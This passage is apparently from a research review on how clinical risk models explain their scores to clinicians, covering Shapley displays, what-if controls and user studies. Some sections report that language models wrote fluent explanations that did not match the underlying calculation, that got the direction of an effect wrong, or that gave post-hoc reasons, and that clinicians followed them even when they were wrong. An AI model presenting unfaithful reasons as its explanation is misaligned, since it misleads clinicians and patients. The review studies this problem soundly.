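Sarpong and Commey list similar misreadings from published work, including the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount attributed to it. A causal claim needs separate evidence of what an intervention does, such as a trial or a defensible causal model.

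### Two prototypes built on Shapley values

In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) drew five versions of a Shapley display for a model that predicts deaths in a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees with 146 inputs, far too many to give each its own bar. The researchers discussed the displays with 21 nurses and doctors in three focus groups.

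Participants preferred percentages to odds, and wanted all inputs derived from one measurement, such as blood pressure, under a single heading. They also asked for a more prominent baseline risk, because a predicted risk of 40% is more worrying if the baseline is 2%. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display, while doctors wanted one they could explore. Some participants were confused by the "force plot", which shows contributions pushing against each other along one line, so the final design uses horizontal bars.

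Grouping makes the display shorter but can hide part of the calculation. If a child's latest blood pressure adds 6 points and its recent trend subtracts 5, a combined bar shows only 1 point. The final design therefore lets users hover over a group to see its separate inputs, and lists each input's value and contribution in a table.

The participants also showed how a faithful list can help a clinician disagree with a score. They said they would worry less about a high risk caused by a low coma score if they knew the child was sedated. The model did not use medicines as inputs, so its risk estimate did not account for sedation. A clinician who knows about the sedation and can see that the coma score drove the risk has a good reason to discount it.

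Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues in Zurich had a less encouraging experience with a tool for patients who have had a bleed around the brain. The tool predicts whether a patient will develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the brain, in the next 48 hours. For *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (2023), they surveyed 95 doctors and nurses, held a focus group with three clinicians and three developers, and conducted 11 interviews over about a year.

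The prototype showed an overall score of 0.8, the average of one score based on facts known at admission and another based on changing laboratory results. A bar chart of Shapley values explained the admission score, and a heat map of Shapley values over time explained the laboratory score. The bar chart made sense to one senior doctor, who had no use for the heat map and said, "I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know what staff had done on the day the risk rose, and whether giving a drug would bring it down.

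Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that the developers wanted to make the model interpretable, while the clinicians wanted to know whether its results were clinically plausible. But clinicians did learn something from the Shapley values that they could not have learned from the patient's results. One doctor saw that a high white cell count had raised the predicted risk, knew of no evidence for the link, and wondered whether it was a random correlation. The suspicion was reasonable, because the model had 60 inputs and its development data covered only 143 patients. A list that showed only medically expected factors would have been more reassuring, but it would have given the doctor less reason to question the model.

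The two prototypes suggest that presentation matters, since the Pittsburgh participants mostly welcomed bars and the Zurich doctor rejected a heat map. But both studies collected opinions and did not measure whether the displays improved decisions.

### What-if controls

A what-if control avoids dividing credit among inputs. In the example with lactate and blood pressure, setting lactate to normal lowers the score from 30% to 8%. Setting only blood pressure to normal lowers it to 6%, and setting both lowers it to 2%. These four scores fully describe the model, whereas several models would produce the same Shapley values of 13 and 15. Nobody could try every combination of 300 inputs, but each score shown would still be exactly what the model computes.

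*Marrying Medical Domain Knowledge With Deep Learning on Electronic Health Records* describes a prototype in which the user can remove diagnosis codes or add a drug. The screen then shows the updated risk as a red line beside the original, which is dashed and grey. The Duke physician could have used a control like this to test their theory about blood cultures in a few seconds, as long as it let them delete the order.

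"What if her lactate were normal?" can be mistaken for a question about treatment. Bienefeld and colleagues saw limited use for a what-if control in Zurich, partly because of this risk and partly because the unit's clinicians had little time to experiment. A doctor who lowered the creatinine value on the screen would see a lower score and might think that improving the patient's kidney function would prevent the brain injury, but the model had learned only that high creatinine and brain injury tend to occur together.

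*PerioTwin-DeltaCRED* reports odd results from a model that predicts poor response to treatment for gum disease. When the researchers reduced the depth of gum pockets in patients' data by half a millimetre, the average predicted risk rose by about 7 percentage points, although shallower pockets are healthier. They had left unchanged another measure of gum damage that is closely correlated with pocket depth in real patients. When they changed both together, the risk stayed almost the same. Switching the treatment in the data to one that included laser therapy lowered the predicted risk by about 10 points, but the researchers warn that this does not show a benefit, because treatments were not randomly assigned.

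Other designers encourage the causal reading. *Assisting clinical diagnosis with interpretable fuzzy probabilistic modelling* suggests that clinicians could use a what-if control to test the effects of interventions, where applicable. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes a display in which the user chooses a plan for fluids and for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and sees the risk for patients given that plan. Doctors usually give vasopressors to the sickest patients, so unless the model corrects for this, the drugs could look harmful even when they save lives.

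Ordinary risk scores have a related weakness. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* explains that a doctor deciding whether to start statins needs to know the patient's risk without them. But the data behind the score usually include people who started treatment later, which lowers the recorded risk. Causal methods can estimate risks with and without treatment, but they need stronger assumptions and often better data.

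*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany about a tool for heart failure. They valued being shown which changes would lower a score, but the paper concludes that such explanations need careful limits before anyone uses them to choose a treatment. At a minimum, they would need a label such as "This changes the estimate, not necessarily the patient's risk".

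### Text written by language models

A language model can turn a score and a patient's record into a readable paragraph. Whether the paragraph explains the score depends on what the language model received.

In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model the data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and the risk of death calculated by a separate tree-based model. They asked it to explain the risk, but did not tell it how the tree-based model worked. For 14 patients, they compared the factors in its explanations with the three that had the largest Shapley values. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1, with two lists of three that share one factor scoring 0.2.

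| | Single prompt | Four-step process |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top Shapley factors | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Text agreed with the predicted level of risk | 93% | 79% |
| Use of clinical guidelines | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Plausibility | 0.67 | 0.70 |

With a single prompt, half of the explanations included none of the top three factors. The four-step process, which included a guideline check, produced explanations that were more medically grounded and slightly more plausible, but further from what the tree-based model had used. The figures are rough because there were only 14 patients, and the language model was weak by current standards. A stronger one would have the same problem, though, because the prompt contained nothing about the calculation. The explanations are patient risk profiles in prose. Even if the tree-based model had random weights, they could discuss the patient's age and low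 oxygen, perhaps convincingly.

A better design gives the language model the attributions and asks it to put them into words. The narratives in *NEURON* (2026) covered factors that made up 94% of the total Shapley credit and scored 0.79 on a measure of how well they made sense, compared with 0.27 for the raw values. Such text can be no more faithful than the attributions behind it, and it can introduce errors.

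Those errors tend to occur where the model contradicts common sense. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several language models on tasks such as credit scoring. All of them reported at least 90% of the input values correctly, but they were less accurate about whether an input had raised or lowered the score. In one credit dataset, three facts that sound bad, including having no checking account, counted in the applicant's favour. These three caused 43% of the errors about direction. The stronger language models handled such cases correctly.

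In medicine, the equivalent would be a narrative that listed asthma as a reason for a high risk of death when the model had used it to lower the risk. The text would hide the fault a clinician most needs to see. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which also concerns credit, warns that a fluent but ungrounded explanation can be more persuasive than the correct one.

Software can check for these mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the table of Shapley values, and sends back any mismatch for correction. It does not check whether the Shapley values describe the model accurately.

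*Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system in which a language model calls other software to answer questions about risk. When a user asks for a risk, the reason for it, or the effect of changing an input, the system runs the risk calculator or attribution method and reports the result. It answered 126 of 127 questions about cardiovascular risk correctly, compared with 56 for the same language model without the tools. When asked which inputs the British risk score QRisk3 uses, the model without tools included at least one wrong input in nine of ten answers. The tested models are now old, but the design remains sound because the numbers come from the calculation. Users can also see which tool the system called and with what inputs, so they can check the answer.

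### What a risk factor list must contain

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for research papers that use feature attribution. It is too long for a ward screen, but a shorter version can distinguish a model explanation from a list of abnormal results. The example below uses the patient with a 30% risk.

| The list must show | Example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| That the factors come from the model's calculation | "What moved this score, calculated at 14:00" | Readers may be looking at abnormal results |
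| The baseline risk and whom it describes | "2%, patients with neither sign" | The size of each contribution has no clear meaning |
| The direction and size of each contribution, with units | "Raised lactate: +13 percentage points" | A factor that lowered the risk can look like one that raised it |
| The combined contribution of everything left off the list | "All other inputs: 0" | The listed factors may account for only a small part of the score |
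| The values the model received, including missing ones | "Lactate 2.9, taken at 12:10" | Staff cannot spot a wrong or outdated input |

The model facts sheet can include the name of the attribution method, how it handles correlated inputs, and the results of tests such as replacing the model's weights with random numbers. Few clinicians will need these details during a shift, but the hospital should have them before it buys the tool.

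Houston Methodist's "contributing factors", as its tip sheet describes them, do not meet these requirements. The HeartScore pie chart comes closer, but it needs an extra line for age and the other factors it leaves out. Barda and colleagues' final design comes closest. It shows the predicted and baseline risks, each input's contribution and the values behind it, and a graph that highlights the measurements the software used. A ward that adopted it would still need to state which patients the baseline describes.

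## Do clinicians understand and trust the tools better with these displays?

Papers on risk displays often merge four outcomes: whether clinicians like the display, trust the tool, accept its advice, and understand the model well enough to predict and criticise its scores. The table shows each outcome for a nurse whose hospital uses model B, the invented sepsis model that depends mostly on whether a doctor has ordered blood cultures.

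| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example with model B |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the display | Ratings of clarity, preferences between designs | The nurse finds the red results easy to read |
| Trusting the tool | Ratings of confidence or reliability | She believes that 27% is about right |
| Accepting its advice | How far a decision moves towards the recommendation | She calls a doctor because of the score |
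| Predicting or criticising the model | Questions with right and wrong answers | She can tell that the score would drop to 3% without the culture order |

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a model that detects abnormal heartbeats and explains its results with Shapley values and text from a language model. Of 12 cardiologists who read these reports, 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and the paper presents this as directly addressing the black-box problem. But the survey only asked the cardiologists how far they agreed with five statements, so it didn't test whether they understood the reports.

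### What clinicians like

In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies, published between 2020 and 2024, of what hospital staff thought of tools that explain their predictions. The review includes studies of the Pittsburgh and Zurich prototypes. All 16 studies relied on interviews or focus groups, and most of the tools had not reached routine use.

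Staff generally wanted a short summary with more detail on request, colours for severity, and simple bar charts or line graphs. They preferred whole-number percentages. One cardiologist objected that 58.6% implied an accuracy for which there might be no evidence. Participants in four studies had trouble understanding Shapley plots or values.

The cardiovascular professionals Haas and colleagues interviewed were more positive about Shapley values. Several found the axis labels and units unclear at first, and one did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation cleared this up, and most then found the chart intuitive. Participants in the other studies may therefore have had trouble partly because they got too little instruction on an unfamiliar chart.

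In nine of the 16 studies, staff wanted explanations so they could check the tool's output. Dietitians using a malnutrition score, for example, looked at the contributing factors when they doubted a result. Staff were also more willing to accept a prediction when its reasons agreed with what they already knew. One participant in Haas and colleagues' study approved of a chart because its top factor, a blood marker of heart strain, "matches what I would have guessed". Checking the factors can expose a strange one, such as the white cell count that puzzled the Zurich doctor. Sensible factors are weaker grounds for reassurance, because the model can still give them the wrong weights.

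Two of the reviewed studies show that how much clinicians like a display can differ greatly from how well they understand it. In one, ten Spanish oncologists were shown similar past patients as part of the explanation for a prediction of lung cancer relapse. Most found the examples confusing and disliked the display, but they made the valid criticism that the system seemed only to retrieve records, without showing how the model had analysed the data.

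In the other study, seven Canadian physicians tried a tool that scored the severity of COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. They valued being able to switch on an overlay of the areas that had contributed most to the score. But the screen also showed vital signs and laboratory results, and the physicians wrongly assumed that the score included these. A doctor who makes this mistake may give a low oxygen level too little weight, thinking the score already reflects it. This error and its opposite, counting the same evidence twice, both occur because the screen does not mark which facts are inputs to the score.

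### Explaining the score or helping with the patient

Staff in eight of the reviewed studies also wanted the tool to suggest what to do next, and some used the listed factors to look for things they could change. Van Dort and colleagues point out that most of the models were not designed for this.

Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025) explored the same problem in *Be Really Careful about That* by showing 15 doctors and nurses prototype displays of deterioration scores. Some considered the make-up of the score a low priority, but became more interested when the information would help them care for the patient. One physician said that a list of results looks like advice about what to worry about, but that the same list would read as an account of the score if it were introduced with "if you want to know why this score is three, click here". The physician called these "two very different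 things in my mind". The first is a patient risk profile and the second is a model explanation, and the physician suggested distinguishing them with a clearer heading.

The paper's title comes from another physician's warning. An interviewer suggested marking both abnormal results and each result's contribution to the score. The physician replied that record systems already use colour and bold type to flag abnormal values, and that staff would not switch to a second scheme in a stressful moment. Showing contributions in colour therefore means working against clinicians' habit of reading colour as a sign of an abnormal value.

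Some answers suggested that clinicians did not fully understand what a contribution is. One nurse liked the idea of seeing the values behind a score, because a critically low potassium would mean the patient needed potassium. But a critically low potassium needs treatment whether or not the model uses the potassium value.

A physician who described giving fluids to a patient with low blood pressure asked about the score, "How does it know what I did?" Butler and colleagues treat this as a sign that some clinicians did not understand prediction models well. The question is also sensible, because a score that does not include treatments among its inputs may miss something important about the patient, as the Pittsburgh participants saw with sedation.

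Mingels (2026) found a similar gap between clinicians and developers in a new analysis of interviews from the Netherlands. The eight clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use and act on a tool's output, while the eight AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Neither kind of information explains how the model reached a particular score, so a display that gives clinicians what they ask for may be popular without improving their understanding of the model.

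### Trust in a tool that staff already use

Prototype studies cannot show whether clinicians' opinions of a tool last in daily work. Since 2023, Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML, a tool inside the health record that predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of an operation or need more than 24 hours in intensive care. Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it in the hospital's pre-admission centre.

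Staff thought CARES-ML was promising for ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. Its risk outputs were generic and seldom went beyond what they already thought, so using the tool felt like following a procedure. They trusted it less in particular because they could not see which inputs the model used and because there was little evidence at the time that it improved patients' outcomes. A screen could list the inputs, but only a study of outcomes could show whether the tool helps patients.

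Other complaints were unrelated to how the model worked. Staff lacked clear instructions for acting on a result, the interface was fragmented, and training was inconsistent. Unclear roles and professional hierarchy left nobody feeling fully responsible for acting on the score. The Sepsis Watch nurses, who had proper training and a clear role, trusted their tool without seeing an explanation of its output. The two tools differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that clear roles and good training can matter as much for trust as an explanation does.

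*Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on the utility of chronic postsurgical pain prediction profiles* reports similar doubts about risk profiles for lasting pain after surgery. Staff saw the profiles as poorly matched to clinical work, though possibly useful for more personal care. Some feared that patients with a high predicted risk could lose the chance of an operation. Explaining the model better would not remove that fear, because it concerns what surgeons might do with the score.

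### How far clinicians follow the advice

Acceptance is easier to measure than trust, because researchers can record a decision before and after the clinician sees the tool's advice. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood for an operation, the tool recommends six, and the surgeon settles on four. The weight of advice is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 0.5. A surgeon who ignored the tool would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1.

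*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They worked through six written cases with each of three versions of a tool. The first version showed only the tool's result, the second added Shapley values, and the third added both Shapley values and a clinical explanation in words. The order of the versions varied between participants. Participants also filled in questionnaires about trust, satisfaction with the explanation and usability.

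| What clinicians saw | Weight of advice | Trust (out of 40) | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.50 | 25.8 | 18.6 | 60.3 |
| Result and Shapley values | 0.61 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 68.5 |
| Result, Shapley values and clinical text | 0.73 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 72.7 |

Every measure rose with each addition. The Shapley values did not make the tool seem more complicated, as the average rating for unnecessary complexity was about 2 out of 5 for all three versions. Shapley values did better here than the interview studies suggest.

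None of these measures tests understanding. The usability questionnaire includes items on whether people would like to use the system often and felt confident using it, which measure liking and trust. The weight of advice measures how far clinicians moved towards the recommendation, whether it was good or bad. The abstract reports no comparison of correct and incorrect advice, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.73 shows that the text persuaded clinicians, but not whether they made better decisions.

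The design also makes it hard to say what the clinical text contributed. Clinicians saw the text only together with the Shapley values, so the text alone might have worked just as well. And they might have accepted the advice because the text gave good medical reasons for it, whether or not those reasons had determined the tool's result.

Participants from surgical departments trusted the tool more with the full explanation but did not clearly follow it more, which is why acceptance and trust need separate measures. Their average trust rose from 25.1 with the result only to 30.9 with the full explanation. Their weight of advice, the measure of acceptance, rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group was small, so the experiment may have missed a real effect.

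Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them, according to Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025). Asking clinicians whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do.

### The 30% that was not a chance of survival

A display can mislead even its designers. *Design of an interface to communicate artificial intelligence-based prognosis for patients* (Staes, Beck and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for people with advanced cancer who are considering another round of treatment. The model sorts patients into those with a "low" chance of surviving six months and those who are "likely" to survive. The team improved the screen over five rounds, interviewing 13 oncologists along the way.

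The model assigned patients to groups by comparing an internal value with a threshold of 30%. Some of the team at first believed that the model's output was the patient's expected survival, and when an early version of the screen displayed the threshold, people read it as the patient's chance of surviving. The team discovered the mistake when it looked at further charts from its technical members. One oncologist objected that 30% seemed an arbitrary level to call good and that "that number should be higher", which would be a reasonable complaint about a survival rate but is not relevant to a sorting threshold.

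The team removed the threshold and the internal value from the screen, which prevented a serious misreading. In their place, it showed how many past patients in the same risk group, with the same type of cancer and at the same stage of treatment, had survived six months. Oncologists learn less about the model from the new figure, but more of what they need for a conversation with the patient.

The list of inputs is a more doubtful example. The team first showed the 14 most influential inputs, then all 45, because that part of the screen was meant to show which data the model had used. Oncologists also expected to see the type of cancer and where it had spread. The original model did not use these, so the team added them to the model, although their Shapley values were very low. The list was still accurate, but an oncologist who saw "cancer type" on it would probably assume that it mattered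 a good deal to the prediction.

The oncologists' average rating did not rise after the team fixed several problems with the screen. Five oncologists gave the fourth version an average of 5.8 out of 7 on questions about usefulness, trust and similar matters, and four gave the fifth version 5.6. With so few people, the averages could hardly have shown a modest improvement. The team found the misreading of the 30% by discussing the screen in detail and asking oncologists what each part meant.

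### Feeling that you understand

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, asked 94 members of the public and 69 medical students how well they understood an explanation, then tested them on it. All participants read invented cases with a risk of stomach or gullet cancer estimated by QCancer, a British risk calculator.

Some explanations were bar charts of Shapley values. The others used a simpler method, which changes one input at a time to its value in a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex and shows how far the risk falls. This works like a what-if control with the results calculated in advance. Some participants saw the simpler method's results as a chart, and others saw them as a list of sentences.

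People said they understood the simpler method better and trusted it more. On a scale from 0 to 10, lay participants rated their understanding at 5.6 for the Shapley chart, 5.5 for the simpler chart and 6.6 for the sentences, which suggests that the sentences account for most of the improvement. The medical students' ratings were 6.2, 6.8 and 6.7, and only the sentences had a statistically clear lead over the Shapley chart. Lay people trusted the sentences more than the Shapley chart, while the students trusted the simpler chart more.

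The test of understanding asked people to pick the correct definition of the percentages in the explanation from four options, so someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also asked people to name the most important factor in each of four cases.

| | Members of the public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Named the most important factor in at least three of four cases | 72% | 86% |
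| Chose the right definition of the Shapley percentages | about 32% | about 24% |
| Chose the right definition of the simpler method's percentages | about 24% | about 39% |

Most people could find the longest bar, but few knew what its length meant. Only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing. (The definition figures are converted from the odds that Rago and colleagues report.)

One of the wrong definitions described each percentage as a factor's portion of the risk, which is a natural way to read such a list. In the example of a 65-year-old smoker, her predicted risk is 31.9%. According to the sentences, difficulty swallowing increased it by about 31%, her age by 29%, indigestion by 22%, heavy smoking by 18% and loss of appetite by 11%. These add up to 111%, which will badly confuse anyone who reads them as portions. The figures are correct, because the factors reinforce one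 another and removing any one of them would remove much of the risk.

The study did not test Shapley explanations written as sentences, because the researchers could not think of one that was both accurate and easy to follow. It therefore cannot fully separate the effects of the explanation method and the format. It also combined the results for charts and sentences in the definition test, so it cannot show whether lay people understood more with sentences or only felt that they did.

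### Questions with right answers

A more recent study with clinicians seems to contradict these results. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians a sepsis tool's screen with and without Shapley values. Each clinician assessed eight real cases. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they said the values had improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result, and all 30 preferred the screen with the values.

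The result is good evidence that clinicians can learn to read such a chart. Whether it shows more depends on what counted as a correct interpretation, which the abstract does not define. If clinicians only had to say which results had raised or lowered the score, 98% would fit well with Rago and colleagues' finding that most people can pick out the most important factor, but it would not mean that clinicians could say what the score would be if a result changed. All the clinicians reported better understanding, but this is weak evidence, because Rago and colleagues' participants also rated their own understanding as middling to good and then mostly failed to choose the right definition.

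Letting people change the inputs is a more direct way to teach them what a model does. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) built a display of type 2 diabetes risk with controls for age, weight and smoking. They tried it on 15 lay people, who imagined the sample data were their own. Participants rated their understanding of each part of the display from 1 to 5. The researchers then interviewed them and scored how well they had actually understood it.

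The researchers compared nine participants' ratings of their own understanding with the ratings the researchers gave them. The researchers' rating was higher for six of the nine on the main display and for eight on the what-if controls. They conclude that people often underestimate their understanding of such displays. That is a cautious reading of a tiny sample, but the comparison is shaky because a 4 from a participant may not mean the same as a 4 from a researcher. Stricter marking by the researchers could have reversed the result. Most of the participants also had a background in science or technology.

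In the interviews, however, some participants could not tell whether the percentage meant that they had diabetes now or might get it later, and one wondered whether it covered ten years or a lifetime. People who do not know this cannot use the risk score, even if they understand the charts.

The what-if controls unexpectedly lowered some participants' trust in the tool, because they found that lowering the weight could raise the predicted risk or that smoking made no difference. Ngai and colleagues point out that the control changed weight but not related measurements such as cholesterol, so the model may have been scoring combinations unlike those in its training data. The gum disease model behaved oddly for a similar reason. The participants' doubts were well founded, since the controls had shown them how the model actually behaved, but a study that measured only trust would have counted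 the drop as a failure of the display.

Researchers could test for this kind of understanding by asking clinicians to predict a score. For example, they could ask what the invented patient, who scores 27% under both model A and model B, would score if the doctor had not ordered cultures.

| What the clinician sees | Likely answer for model A | Likely answer for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient risk profile | A guess | The same guess |
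| Shapley values | 27% | About 8% |
| What-if control | 27% | 3% |

In model B, Shapley values would attribute about 19 percentage points to the culture order. Subtracting 19 from 27 gives 8%, which is wrong but much closer than a guess, and close enough to show that model B depends heavily on the order. The what-if control would show the exact score. Comparing clinicians' answers across the three displays would show how much they learned about the model from each one, regardless of whether they liked how it looked.

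Tests like this need clinicians' time, and few researchers have involved them even in simpler checks. *Clinical XAI*, a review of 97 studies from 2019 to 2024, found that only a minority reported any validation with clinicians. A second question could test whether clinicians can criticise a model. Researchers could show them a case from the pneumonia model, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, and ask whether anything looks wrong. They could then compare displays in the same way, by the share of clinicians who notice the asthma problem rather than accept the low score.

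## Do decisions improve, and what happens when the tool is wrong?

A useful explanation should make clinicians follow a tool more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and ignoring correct advice is called underreliance. A display that makes clinicians follow the tool more often in both cases is persuasive, but it doesn't help them judge whether the advice is right.

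In an invented example, nurses review 100 patients, and for each one the tool advises either calling a doctor now or continuing to watch. The advice is right for 80 patients and wrong for 20, so rejecting it is the right decision only for those 20.

| What the nurses see | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right decisions out of 100 | Right decisions if the tool were right for only 50 |
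|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 56 of 80 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 68 | 65 |
| Advice and display X | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 76 | 55 |
| Advice and display Y | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 | 80 |

Display X doubles overreliance, but the nurses still make more right decisions with it because the tool is usually right. It would therefore look like a success in a study that reported only average accuracy. With a less accurate tool, the nurses make fewer right decisions with display X than with the advice alone, while display Y improves their decisions with either tool. Researchers can tell the two displays apart only by recording what people do when the tool is wrong. The explanations that raised acceptance among the 63 surgeons and physicians could have had the same effect as either display.

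### Do reasons add anything to the prediction?

The experiments closest to this test use medical images, for which researchers can establish the right answer. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look the result up on a growth chart, so judging age by eye was unfamiliar.

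The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked unaided in the first stage, with the model's estimate in the second, and with the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar-looking parts of images from the model's training data.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop could easily be due to chance, and some of it may reflect practice, since everyone saw the explanations last. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

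The averages also hide large differences between participants. Six of the ten became more accurate with the explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. This is more encouraging about self-reports than the finding by Nagendran and colleagues, though it rests on ten people. One participant, whose accuracy barely changed, wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy "is as much explanation as I need", a view the developers of Sepsis Watch would probably share.

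Estimates of age are seldom exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues defined overreliance as relying on the model when its estimate was less accurate than the clinician's own. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, the clinician first estimates 210 and the model estimates 225. If the clinician then moves to 215, they have overrelied on the model. By this measure, clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, they were about twice as likely to ignore a better estimate from the model as to follow a worse one.

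By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists were more accurate when they saw an AI's prediction with an explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The size of the improvement did not depend on their experience. The explanations imitated the way dermatologists reason, which may be why they helped.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a larger experiment in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs each of skin conditions and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. Each physician saw the AI's prediction with one of four additions: its level of confidence, a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction, similar images, or reasons written by a language model.

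Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7 points. On average, clinicians therefore performed best with the prediction alone, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, but the 8.1-point gap could easily be chance because the researchers had split the physicians into eight groups. The result is evidence that adding reasons did not measurably improve accuracy, but only weak evidence that it did harm. Physicians' confidence did match their accuracy more closely when they saw the written reasons.

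### Following wrong advice

Xu and colleagues also tested 623 people without medical training, who judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
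| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, so all three explanations worked like display X. The written reasons had the best overall result because people saw five right predictions for every wrong one. With a less accurate AI, assuming people behaved the same way, the written reasons would do worse than the prediction alone if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

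The language model rarely invented features of the moles, but it applied loose criteria, such as an uneven shape, to moles that only partly met them. People without training could not tell that the match was poor.

The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted its errors. That may be partly true, since medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. But the physicians' accuracy was already low, so it had little room to fall. A physician who would have named the wrong disease anyway scores no worse after adopting the AI's wrong answer, so accuracy alone cannot show whether physicians resisted the advice. Counting how often they switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would measure this more directly.

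Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), counted how often people followed wrong advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. A control group worked without advice. The others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old language model, as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

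| Advice | Gain in accuracy over working alone (percentage points) | Followed the advice when diagnosis and reasons were right | Followed the advice when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5.0 | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 2.5 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step argument clearly improved on radiologists working alone. Spitzer and colleagues think it helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, and the comparison with the list is consistent with this. Radiologists who saw a list of five possibilities usually accepted the top one even when it was wrong, perhaps because the list seemed complete.

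However, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the step-by-step argument as when they saw the short answer. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for wrong reasons, radiologists who saw the argument followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasons were right. If they were checking the reasoning, they should have hesitated more when it was wrong.

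Some of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it argued step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. The step-by-step arguments still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but no clear advantage in the cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. Those cases are a stricter comparison, though they leave out some of the cases where advice could matter most.

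GPT-4 wrote reasons that supported its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the argument was also not a model explanation in the sense used here.

Wrong AI advice can badly mislead doctors even without a persuasive argument. In a 2024 trial, 220 American physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice and either a box around the important area or a typical image of the same disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw the typical image. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the trial cannot show whether explanations made overreliance worse.

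*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* suggests, plausibly, that the box helped because it directed physicians to the relevant part of the image. If so, it would have helped whether or not the model had used that area. An explanation that improves decisions may therefore do so by describing the patient.

### Asking for a judgement first

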